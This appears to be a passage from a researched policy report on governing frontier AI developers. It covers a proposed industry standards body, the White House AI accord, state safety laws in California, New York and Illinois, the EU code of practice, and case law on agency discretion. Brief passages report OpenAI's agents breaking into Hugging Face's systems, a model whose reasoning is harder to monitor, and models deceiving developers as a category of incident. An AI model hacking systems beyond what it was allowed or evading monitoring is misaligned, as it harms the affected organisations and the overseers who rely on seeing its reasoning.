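The Supreme Court decided such a case, *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head*, in 1988. Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires, had recruited about 230 people to join a private standards association and vote at its annual meeting. The association then rejected, by four votes, a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The Court refused to exempt Allied Tube, one of the steel makers, from antitrust liability, even though many governments routinely copied the association's code into law.

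Government supervision can shield private rules from antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law didn't apply to the exchange's fixed commission rates, because the Securities and Exchange Commission had the power to supervise them. Hassabis's body might get similar protection if Congress gave a federal agency authority over its rules. A purely private body probably wouldn't, but it could reduce its antitrust risk by publishing its tests, admitting competitors on equal terms and allowing appeals. A shared safety test should also be easier to defend than a private agreement among competitors to slow their releases, because such an agreement directly limits what customers can buy.

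### The industry's own standards body

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight. They have tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

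Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal involvement. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of The Information's report, gives the fullest account of how that failed. The White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

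SAFA would support outside testing before release and set rules for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify independent auditors and specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises. The working group hasn't settled whether SAFA should run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that SAFA's powers over a company that broke the rules are also unsettled.

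SAFA's planned coverage is narrower than Hassabis's. The working group expects to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of assessments, though they could be included later if their models reached a threshold that SAFA would define. SAFA's founders would therefore help decide which of their competitors needed testing, and Gomez's objection applies especially strongly to that power. Leaving Meta out would also weaken SAFA as a common body, because Meta is one of the large American developers.

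No launch had been reported by 4 December 2026. The companies hoped to start by the end of the year or early in 2027, but some headlines suggest more progress than the evidence supports. ETV Bharat wrote that the companies had already approached Krishnan to be chief executive, but 李 describes him as one of several candidates and adds that the group hadn't formally approached everyone on the list. Most of these articles rely on the same unnamed people who spoke to The Information, so a claim repeated in several of them isn't independently confirmed.

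Taking the job would put Krishnan, the adviser who ruled out an FDA for AI, in charge of the industry's substitute for one. A former participant in the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical of such projects in general, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to fears about AI by founding another organisation.

### Evaluators inside a company

On 12 September, Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic. Evaluators who are there all year could notice an ignored warning or a hurried test and ask the engineers about it, whereas ordinary testers, who visit for a few weeks before a release, see only what the company has prepared.

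American bank regulators keep examiners permanently at the largest banks. The law gives those examiners a right to information, and their agencies can punish a bank. Anthropic's evaluators would have similar access, but Anthropic, rather than the law, would grant it. Their usefulness would depend on whether they could publish criticism without Anthropic's approval and whether Anthropic could end the arrangement after a damaging finding. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol shows why the right to publish matters, since OpenAI's lawyers had to approve its post.

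Applying one standard to every developer would be difficult even if they all made the same promise. If each company had its own evaluator with separate criteria, the assessments would be detailed but hard for outsiders to compare. One organisation could place staff in every company and use the same tests, but companies might worry about their secrets reaching competitors. Evaluators who stay at a company for a long time may also come to see problems as the company does.

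### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. It has four main commitments, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. Each company would:

- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, and keep them from hacking into systems in unintended ways
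- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check the same thing
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet to develop standards and best practices. They accepted that it might later make sense to turn the commitments into law, which resembles Hassabis's proposal to start with a voluntary stage and then make it compulsory. But he would have a single body test every developer's models, whereas under the accord each company chooses its own controls and hires its own auditor. This is closer to the position of Zuckerberg, who called the accord a start, and it may explain why he and Huang could sign.

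Under the accord, the auditor checks only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", which is a narrower task than a capability test. An auditor could truthfully give a good report to a company with weak controls, as long as they worked as the company intended. The report would go to the board committee, and none of the four commitments is to publish it.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. For instance, a firm might audit controls it had helped design. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from accreditation rules, but the gap she describes is real.

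Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". According to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), he suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole effort. The companies were already doing or had previously promised some of what they agreed to, so keeping the accord may require only modest changes. Nobody announced a way to enforce it at the signing.

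The accord became somewhat more concrete on 3 December, when officials from the administration's AI task force met representatives of the signatories. CNA (2026) reports that the White House statement gives two deadlines.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
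| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The wording is weakest for the board review, which the companies only "aim" to hold. The schedule is also tight. A company that hadn't chosen an auditor by 3 December had four weeks to find one, and an auditor hired on the last permitted day would have a month before the board's review. The first review may therefore show little more than that the company has set up the required teams and procedures. CNA mentions no penalty for missing either date.

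The deadlines still make the accord easier to check. Anyone can ask on 1 January whether each of the six companies has hired an auditor, and a company that hasn't will look worse than the others. That gives the accord some force, though probably not enough to make a company accept an expensive delay because its auditor objected. It will be harder to tell whether the companies' standards are similar, because "minimum internal standards" could mean a common minimum or six different ones.

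A commitment tied to a president may also end sooner. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked sixteen companies whether they would keep their promises to the Biden White House (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, 2024). Only some explicitly said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

### California's designated auditors

California Governor Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, that address who may call themselves an independent AI auditor. Some summaries describe older drafts of the bills, which would have done much more than the final laws.

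In an early version of SB 813, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have approved private organisations to certify AI models and withdraw certification from those that fell short. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This presumption would have given developers a strong reason to seek voluntary certification, but it might also have encouraged them to look for the most lenient certifier.

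Legislators removed the presumption. A later version would have created a state commission to develop standards for assessing AI models, including what the California State Assembly analysis calls an "advanced safety standard". Legislators then dropped the commission and gave a smaller task to the state's Government Operations Agency.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the signed text, which requires the agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". An applicant must show technical expertise and explain its proposed tests and methods. A designated organisation may charge the companies it assesses market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for reasons including conflicts of interest and misleading audit reports.

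No developer has to hire one of these organisations, because SB 813 expressly avoids making an audit a condition of developing or deploying AI in California. The law in Illinois, by contrast, will make audits compulsory. SB 813 also creates no liability merely for failing to meet a standard. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer might pay for an audit to have better evidence, but it would not get the near-guarantee that the early draft offered.

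AB 1405 is stricter, but it regulates auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must avoid financial interests that would impair their independence, and they can't seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft also barred them from taking such a job for a year afterwards. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the Attorney General.

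These rules would fill part of the gap Desai found in the White House accord, but only after companies had been using auditors for two years. They also wouldn't give the auditors a common test, because each organisation proposes its own methods when it applies. The agency only has to align its own procedures and criteria with existing audit standards where practicable. A shared standard is most likely to come from the working groups that SB 813 requires, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency must report the groups' findings to the legislature, but it doesn't have to make developers follow them.

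## Laws that make existing company practice compulsory

Since January 2026, California has required large developers to keep the promises in their own safety frameworks, and New York and Illinois have passed nearly the same rule. California doesn't require developers to hire the auditors it designates. In the EU, independent experts wrote an official code of practice that developers can follow to help show that they comply with the AI Act.

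In California, a developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law, even if no other law requires what it promised. In the EU, by contrast, a developer must meet the AI Act's general duties, and a broken promise is evidence that it may not have met them.

### How the state laws work

Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must do four things:

1. Write a framework that covers ten topics, and publish it.
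2. Follow the framework.
3. Publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising the risk assessments it carried out under the framework, their results and how far outside evaluators took part.
4. Avoid materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following the framework.

The Attorney General can seek a penalty for a failure at any of these steps. A false statement isn't a violation if the developer made it in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it.

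A system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information, so companies can keep their current format. But they can no longer publish it late, as several did in 2025. xAI released Grok 4 without a card in July 2025, and if it did the same today with a model that large, it could face a penalty. Google's three-week delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro might still be legal, because Epoch AI's list of models above California's compute threshold doesn't include that model.

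SB 53 leaves most of the difficult decisions to the company.

| Subject | What SB 53 requires | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Describe how it sets them and tests for them | How high they are |
| Safeguards | Describe how it applies them after a worrying result | Which ones to use |
| Outside evaluators | Describe its approach, and disclose their role in each report | Whether to use any |
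| Release | Describe how it reviews the evidence before deciding | Whether to release |
| Use inside the company | Describe how it manages the risk, and send the state summaries, normally every three months | How much risk to accept |
| Changes to the framework | Review it yearly, and publish material changes with reasons | What to change |

New York's version has slightly stronger wording. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, whereas California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. In New York, the developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write regulations to implement the Act, including extra reporting requirements, and could eventually specify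 how much detail is enough.

Illinois also requires yearly audits. From January 2028, a large developer must have a framework and hire an independent auditor to check whether it has complied. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill that became the law, gives the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

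New York and Illinois will also require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details. The requirement is a little like a licence, except that developers don't have to pass a safety test. The penalty for operating without filing the statement is $1,000 a day.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as using the same core template. A developer that operates nationally will probably write one framework for all three, because separate versions would take more work and invite awkward comparisons. If it does, New York's requirement for detail will also affect the framework that Californians read.

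### Why the laws stay close to company practice

CSIS found that the state bills with the heaviest duties failed, while more modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the later bills that CSIS examined in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan includes that requirement.

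Requirements for outside evaluation nearly disappeared as well. California's legislators added a duty to retain a third-party evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it from the final text. An early version of New York's RAISE Act had a similar duty, which met fierce opposition and was also dropped. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois kept a compulsory audit. One guess is that its bill had room for one new demand because it otherwise followed two existing laws.

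New York's legislators first set the maximum penalty at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment also cut these to $1 million and $3 million, closer to California's penalties.

Legislators who copy existing practice face less resistance because the leading companies have little to change. Those companies can no longer quietly stop publishing their frameworks, however. The laws should matter more to a large developer that never had a framework. But a practice that companies haven't already adopted is much harder to get into a statute, so copying mostly preserves the norms the industry has chosen for itself.

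### A skipped test

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help novices make biological weapons. A competitor is about to launch a similar product, so the developer releases its model without running the test.

In California, a developer that skips a test named in its framework violates SB 53 even if the model turns out to be harmless. The developer must also publish a report on the model. Falsely claiming in the report that it ran the test would be a second violation, and admitting that it didn't would give the Attorney General evidence of the first. It could try omitting the test, because SB 53 requires summaries of the assessments that the developer carried out. A reader who compared the report with the framework would notice the omission, but only because the framework named the test.

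The state can also learn of violations from employees. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against staff who manage these risks and tell the Attorney General about a violation they have reasonable cause to believe happened. Large developers must also give such staff a way to report problems anonymously inside the company.

New York's law works in much the same way from January 2027. In Illinois, from 2028, the auditor should find the missing test, because the audit report must describe any material deviation and the developer's reasons for it. But a developer that skipped the test just after one audit might sell the model for nearly a year before the next. Failing to hire an auditor would be a further violation, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*.

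The penalties below are the maximums if the developer also lies in its report and the courts in New York and Illinois treat the lie as a subsequent violation.

| State | Skipping the test | Lying about it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| New York | $1 million | $3 million | $4 million |
| Illinois, from 2028 | $1 million | $3 million | $4 million |

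If all three states sued and won the maximum, the developer would pay $10 million, or about nine hours of revenue. None of the three laws lets the Attorney General take the model off the market because the developer skipped the test. The laws also don't create a private right to sue over the violation, although they leave existing legal remedies in place.

The developer might also try to delete the promise from its framework before releasing the model. SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to publish a material change, so it could release the model weeks before publishing the new framework. A court might well hold that the developer had to follow the old version until it published the new one, but SB 53 doesn't explicitly settle the point. A state could prevent this by making changes take effect only on publication.

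In the EU the same developer could face a much larger fine, of up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum in this example would be $300 million. The Commission would have to show that the developer had breached a duty under the AI Act, such as the duty to evaluate its model. A developer that skipped its only biological test would have a weak defence. One that promised ten tests and ran nine good ones might still satisfy the Act, although it would have broken California's law.

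### What the EU's code adds

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models, which the AI Act treats as posing "systemic risk". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what those developers agree to do.

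A signatory first writes a framework, much as in California, but it must decide more in advance. In the framework, it must set risk tiers, justify them, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities.

Before releasing a model, a signatory identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk isn't acceptable, the company adds safeguards and repeats the process. Signatories must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) reports that no company's framework covered all of these risks comprehensively when the code came out. The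 code also requires estimates of the probability and severity of harm, which companies rarely made. The experts therefore went beyond existing practice, probably because they were writing a voluntary code and didn't need a legislative majority for each provision.

At least once a year, a signatory must check whether its framework is still adequate and whether it has followed it, noting any lapses and the reasons for them. It must also keep the framework at least "state-of-the-art". The code doesn't fix the meaning of that phrase, so the requirement can become more demanding as methods improve. If several leading companies adopt a better test for biological risk, a signatory that keeps an older one may have to explain why it is good enough. Informal practice can therefore directly raise a legal expectation without anyone amending the code. This could also make companies wary of adopting an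 expensive new test if they suspect the AI Office will expect them to keep using it.

The second document is a model report, which the signatory sends to the AI Office before putting the model on the EU market. According to METR, the report includes a description of the model, the reasons its risks are acceptable, the safeguards and the role of outside evaluators. The public may see less than in California, because a signatory has to publish summaries of its framework and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

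Finally, the signatory must bring in qualified outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that the signatory may have to give them access to the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Without that version, evaluators can't easily tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or has it but refuses to use it.

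The recommended minimum access is 20 business days, which is four weeks and close to the 30 days in Trump's voluntary programme. Suppose a company preparing its first framework wants to release a model on Tuesday 1 June 2027. Ignoring public holidays, the schedule would be:

- **4 May:** testers have access to the model
- **18 May:** the company has confirmed its framework, at least two weeks before release
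- **25 May:** the AI Office has an unredacted copy, at most five business days later
- **before release on 1 June:** the company sends the model report.

The AI Office could therefore have very little time with the documents before the model is released. The company doesn't need its approval to release the model, so the AI Office can't build a record of refusals beforehand, as the FDA does. It would have to build a record through its decisions after release.

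The code also doesn't tell a company which evaluator to choose. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the UK AI Security Institute access. That alone wouldn't breach the code, since Anthropic could have used another qualified evaluator or relied on an exception.

### When one model vouches for the next

A signatory doesn't need an outside evaluator if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator and failed.

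Under the "similarly safe" rule, a company compares a new model with an earlier one on benchmarks and features such as architecture, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. If the new model performs about the same and has a similar design, the company can rely on the earlier assessment. The earlier model then sets a precedent for how much risk is acceptable. Developers release many small updates, and testing each one from scratch would waste the time of the few people qualified to do it.

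A company usually knows enough only about its own models to make this comparison, so the rule gives each company its own precedents. If the AI Office accepted a fairly risky model from one developer but required a safer one from another, their later models could be held to different standards. The AI Office would have to compare the two developers' reference models with each other to apply the rule uniformly.

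Small differences could also add up. Suppose the reference model scores 60 on a cyberattack test, and a company treats a rise of two points as negligible. If each new model could serve as the reference for the next, the fifth update could score 70 without an outside test. Comparing every update with the last model that outsiders tested would prevent this. According to METR's summary, the code also advises bringing in outside evaluators at least every six months for the most capable models, which would prevent it too.

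### What following the code proves

The AI Act does not say that following the code gives a company a presumption of conformity, but commentators often describe the code this way. AI Frontiers says regulators will assume that a company following the code complies with the law, and *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) calls the code a way to create "a presumption of compliance".

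Article 55 of the Act lets a developer rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. A European standards body writes harmonised standards at the Commission's request. A developer that follows one receives a presumption of conformity, which means the Commission accepts that the developer complies with the duties the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. Following the code does not create this presumption, but the developer can offer its adherence as evidence for the Commission to weigh.

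Article 55 mentions a presumption of compliance for standards but not for codes. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that following the code isn't "conclusive evidence" of compliance, but this does little to distinguish codes from standards, because a presumption isn't conclusive either.

The lack of a presumption of conformity may make fairly little difference in practice. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for demonstrating compliance. It would be awkward for the Commission to fine a company that had done everything in a code it had endorsed. But a signatory that followed the procedures and still released a plainly dangerous model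 would have a weaker defence without the presumption.

The European standards bodies began their AI work with "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, which come under a different part of the Act. No harmonised standard covered the duties in Article 55 when the code appeared in July 2025. In November 2026 Martino Lena still described enforcement as working through the code, which suggests no standard had replaced it by then.

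Companies that don't sign the code still have to comply with the Act. Meta isn't on the Commission's list of signatories, so it must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. An obvious way to do this is to explain, measure by measure, how Meta's own procedures achieve the same result as the code. The code would then be the standard of comparison even for the largest company that rejected it. Meta might persuade the Commission that a different method works just as well, but it would have more to explain. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must do the same for transparency and copyright.

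Mistral signed the code. It was one of the six companies that had promised a framework at Seoul but had not published one by December 2025. If it makes a model in the systemic-risk category, it will have to give the AI Office a framework.

### Whether enforceable promises become vaguer

The main objection to both techniques, and especially to California's, is that they penalize companies for making specific commitments. Suppose one company writes that it "will give outside testers four weeks with every new model", and another writes that it "may seek outside input where appropriate". If both release a model after a week of outside testing, only the first has broken its framework, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to adopt the second company's vaguer wording.

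The fine alone gives a large company a weak reason to take that advice. If there is a 10% chance that the company will break the specific promise, and a 50% chance that the Attorney General would then find out and win, a $1 million penalty gives an expected fine of 0.10 × 0.50 × $1 million = $50,000. Trust from customers and staff is surely worth more than that to a company with billions in revenue. But an investigation would do far more harm than the fine, through legal bills and bad publicity, and lawyers tend to remove risks that bring no obvious benefit.

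Raising the penalty would make companies more careful about both keeping their promises and making them. With a $300 million penalty, the same calculation gives $15 million, enough to affect the wording of a document. This effect on wording matters less in the EU than the size of the fine suggests, because the Commission enforces the duties in the Act. A vague framework doesn't remove those duties and might make compliance harder to prove.

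These laws set minimum contents, which limit how little a company can say. California's penalty applies to a developer that fails to publish "a compliant document", so leaving out one of the ten topics would be a violation. It is harder to judge whether a single bland paragraph on each topic would comply. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that will shape how California manages these risks for years. New York's law requires companies to cover topics "in detail" and allows for regulations, which would address the problem better if the new office uses these provisions. The EU's code goes furthest, since a signatory must justify its risk tiers and say what it would do at each one. However, AI Frontiers notes that companies still define for themselves which risks are acceptable under the code.

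Audits do less to prevent vagueness. METR describes the Illinois audit as procedural: the auditor checks whether the developer followed the required processes, not whether its models are safe. A company that promised almost nothing could pass easily. But the auditor must also assess internal controls in detail, and might report that some promises were too vague to check. A redacted copy of the report becomes public, so that comment could embarrass the company.

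Comparing developers' promises may be the most useful response, because a vague promise is easiest to notice beside a specific one. Rankings like the Future of Life Institute's already make some of these comparisons. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the judgement calls developers make, and have every developer state what it decided on each one and why. She gives the example of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI counted refusals of dangerous tasks as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done them. Another developer might count refusals as failures and report a much safer-looking score. With a common list, the AI Office could see that the two scores meant different things.

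Her proposal wouldn't create a common pass mark, because it doesn't require companies to make the same choice. It would show where a company has said nothing, which is the easiest way to be vague in a framework that companies write for themselves. The American laws are better suited to public comparison because companies must publish their frameworks on their websites. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

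Anyone could test the objection by comparing frameworks from before and after January 2026 and counting how often "will" became "may". Commercial competition could also weaken promises over the same period, so the laws might not explain all of the change. EU and California rules could also have opposite effects. A company that writes a detailed framework for the AI Office has to decide how much of it to put in the public version, which California can enforce.

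### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The Commission can ultimately fine a company or remove a model from the market.

The Commission's known steps against the largest developers are still at the beginning of that list. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

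OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than before, but released the model, treating its alignment as the main safeguard. The code requires a signatory to explain why it considers a model's risks acceptable. If the AI Office accepts OpenAI's explanation, other developers will have a precedent for releasing models that are harder to monitor. If it rejects the explanation and publishes its reasons, they will know what kind of justification it won't accept.

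In an open letter, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to follow up the questions with every available step, including fines. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about their compute use and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies themselves declare. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier companies, which would help with these checks.

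The EU and California have different definitions of what a company must report. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The EU's code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California's definition of a critical safety incident is much narrower, and the attack may not have met it unless it counted as a model deceiving its developer.

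The EU's case also has gaps, since the attack happened before the AI Office could enforce the rules. AI Frontiers also notes that the Act doesn't cover models used only internally, so OpenAI might be able to argue that the Act didn't apply if the agents were running on such a model. The state laws do cover internal use, though mainly through confidential summaries.

California's first official reports on how SB 53 is working are due on 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must report on what whistleblowers have disclosed. Both reports will combine and anonymise the information. They may show how often developers report problems, but companies would learn more from a single lawsuit about what the Attorney General will punish.

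## When consistent practice binds regulators and states

California, New York, Illinois and the EU wrote company practice into legislation. A practice can also gain some legal force without legislation when a public authority has followed it for a long time and people have come to rely on it. How much force it gains depends on the legal system. Publishing a rule and applying it to everyone strengthens the rule in the EU, but in the United States doing so may give a court a reason to strike the rule down.

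### Guidelines and past decisions in the EU

The leading EU case concerns a cartel of companies that sold insulated pipes for district heating. The European Commission fined them under guidelines it had adopted after the offences and even after the hearings. The companies objected that the Commission had always based fines on a company's sales of the product in question. The guidelines instead started from set amounts based on how serious the offence was. Some said they had relied on the old method when they decided to cooperate with the investigation.

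The companies lost in the European Court of Justice's *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2005). The judges held that the Commission must be free to raise fines whenever competition policy requires it, up to the legal maximum of 10% of worldwide turnover. Companies therefore can't have a "legitimate expectation", one that the law protects, that the Commission will keep the old level of fines or the old method of setting them. The Commission also doesn't have to give a company the same discount for cooperating that it gave an earlier one.

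The judges treated published guidelines differently, because an authority that publishes rules of conduct and announces that it will apply them limits its own discretion. If it then departs from them without a good reason, it may breach the principle of equal treatment or the protection of legitimate expectations. The lower court had reasoned that the guidelines were not part of the legal framework for fines. The Court of Justice rejected that premise and held that such guidelines count in principle as "law" under the ban on retroactive punishment. The companies lost on that point too, but only because they could have foreseen that fines might rise.

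In EU competition law, then, an authority binds itself mainly by publishing a rule, and hardly at all by repeating a decision. The rule must be final. Two of the pipe companies had cooperated while the Commission's leniency policy was still a draft, and the court held that they couldn't rely on it. A draft can still strongly influence companies without being legally binding. Parrillo found that American drug companies follow even the FDA's drafts.

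Final guidelines leave some room for exceptions. Van Bael & Bellis' *EU Commission must provide adequate statement of reasons* explains that the Commission may depart from its 2006 fining guidelines if the particular case or the need for deterrence justifies it, but must give its reasons.

Practice carried more weight in an older case. The Commission had tolerated deliveries above a steel quota for two years, then fined a company without warning it that the tolerance had ended. In 1987 the Court of Justice held that the fine violated the company's legitimate expectation. In the pipe case, the court refused to extend this reasoning to competition law, where the Commission has especially wide discretion.

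How these cases apply to the AI Office has to be inferred, because its power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models is only a few months old. The AI Act is probably closer to competition law than to steel quotas, since both the Act and competition law give the Commission wide discretion and let it impose fines based on turnover. If so, a developer couldn't demand approval for a model with hard-to-monitor reasoning merely because the AI Office had accepted GPT-6 Astra. Its claim would be much stronger if the AI Office had published guidelines on what evidence makes up for poor monitoring and the developer had supplied that evidence.

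The Commission's endorsement of the EU code might limit its discretion in a similar way, although it didn't write the code. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission also said it would focus on whether signatories were following the code. If it fined a signatory for doing exactly what the code recommends, the signatory could probably use both the endorsement and the guidelines in court.

### Regular practice in Britain

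British courts give more weight to what an authority has regularly done. GCHQ, the government's signals intelligence agency, had let its staff join trade unions since 1947, and managers had routinely consulted the unions before important changes to working conditions. In January 1984, Margaret Thatcher's government consulted no one before it banned the staff from belonging to national unions.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided the dispute in *Council of Civil Service Unions v Minister for the Civil Service* (1985), the GCHQ case. Lord Fraser held that a legitimate expectation can come from an express promise or from a regular practice that a person can reasonably expect to continue. The unions would therefore have been entitled to consultation, but they lost because the judges accepted the government's argument that consulting them might have provoked strikes that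 endangered national security.

The practice in the GCHQ case supported only a right to be consulted, so the government could still have imposed the ban after listening to the unions. A right to the same outcome as before is harder to establish. In a 2011 UK Supreme Court case, taxpayers claimed that the tax authority had a settled, generous practice on who counted as a British resident. The court held that a practice creates such a right only if it is so clear, widespread and well known that it amounts to a commitment. The taxpayers' evidence fell well short of that.

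If the UK AI Security Institute always showed developers its findings before publishing them, a developer might be able to insist on seeing the next set. This seems a plausible application of the GCHQ case, though no court has ruled on it. The national security exception could easily defeat the claim, since much of the institute's work concerns cyberattacks and biological weapons.

### How uniform guidance can fail in the United States

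US federal agencies are fairly free to change their policies. For years the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) didn't punish broadcasters for a single swear word on live television. In 2004 it announced that one could be enough, and it applied the new policy to two awards shows that Fox had broadcast earlier. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld the change by five votes to four. An agency has to acknowledge that it is changing its policy and give good reasons for the new one, but it needn't prove that the new policy is better. It must explain the change more fully if it now contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

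Fox won when the case returned to the Supreme Court in 2012 because the FCC had not given it fair notice of the stricter policy before the broadcasts. A US agency can therefore drop a consistent practice for the future more easily than it can punish people for having relied on it.

American law is much stricter about guidance. In 1992 the EPA adopted a regulation on the air pollution permits that factories and power stations need. If an emission standard included no regular testing, the state issuing the permit had to add some. In 1998 the EPA issued 19 pages of guidance that required states to check whether the testing was good enough even where a standard already included regular tests, and to add more if it wasn't.

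Electricity companies and trade associations sued, saying state officials were insisting on continuous smoke monitors where the standard called only for a trained observer to look at the plume. The EPA didn't dispute this. The agency had a lot of leverage because it could stop a state from issuing any proposed permit by objecting to it.

In *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), the EPA argued that its guidance, which nearly every state had followed, bound nobody, and it cited a disclaimer in the document's last paragraph. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, dismissed the disclaimer as boilerplate that the EPA had been adding to all its guidance since 1991, and looked instead at how the agency behaved. Guidance is binding "for all practical purposes" if, for example, the agency treats it like a regulation, bases enforcement on it, or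 leads companies to believe that their permits will be invalid unless they comply.

The court set the guidance aside, as the *Environmental Law Reporter* noted in *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (2000). The EPA's uniform treatment of the guidance gave it practical force, which allowed the companies to challenge it. But the EPA lost because it had significantly broadened the 1992 regulation without the public procedure that the Clean Air Act requires. An agency is in a safer position when it consistently applies guidance that explains an existing duty than when it uses guidance to add a new one.

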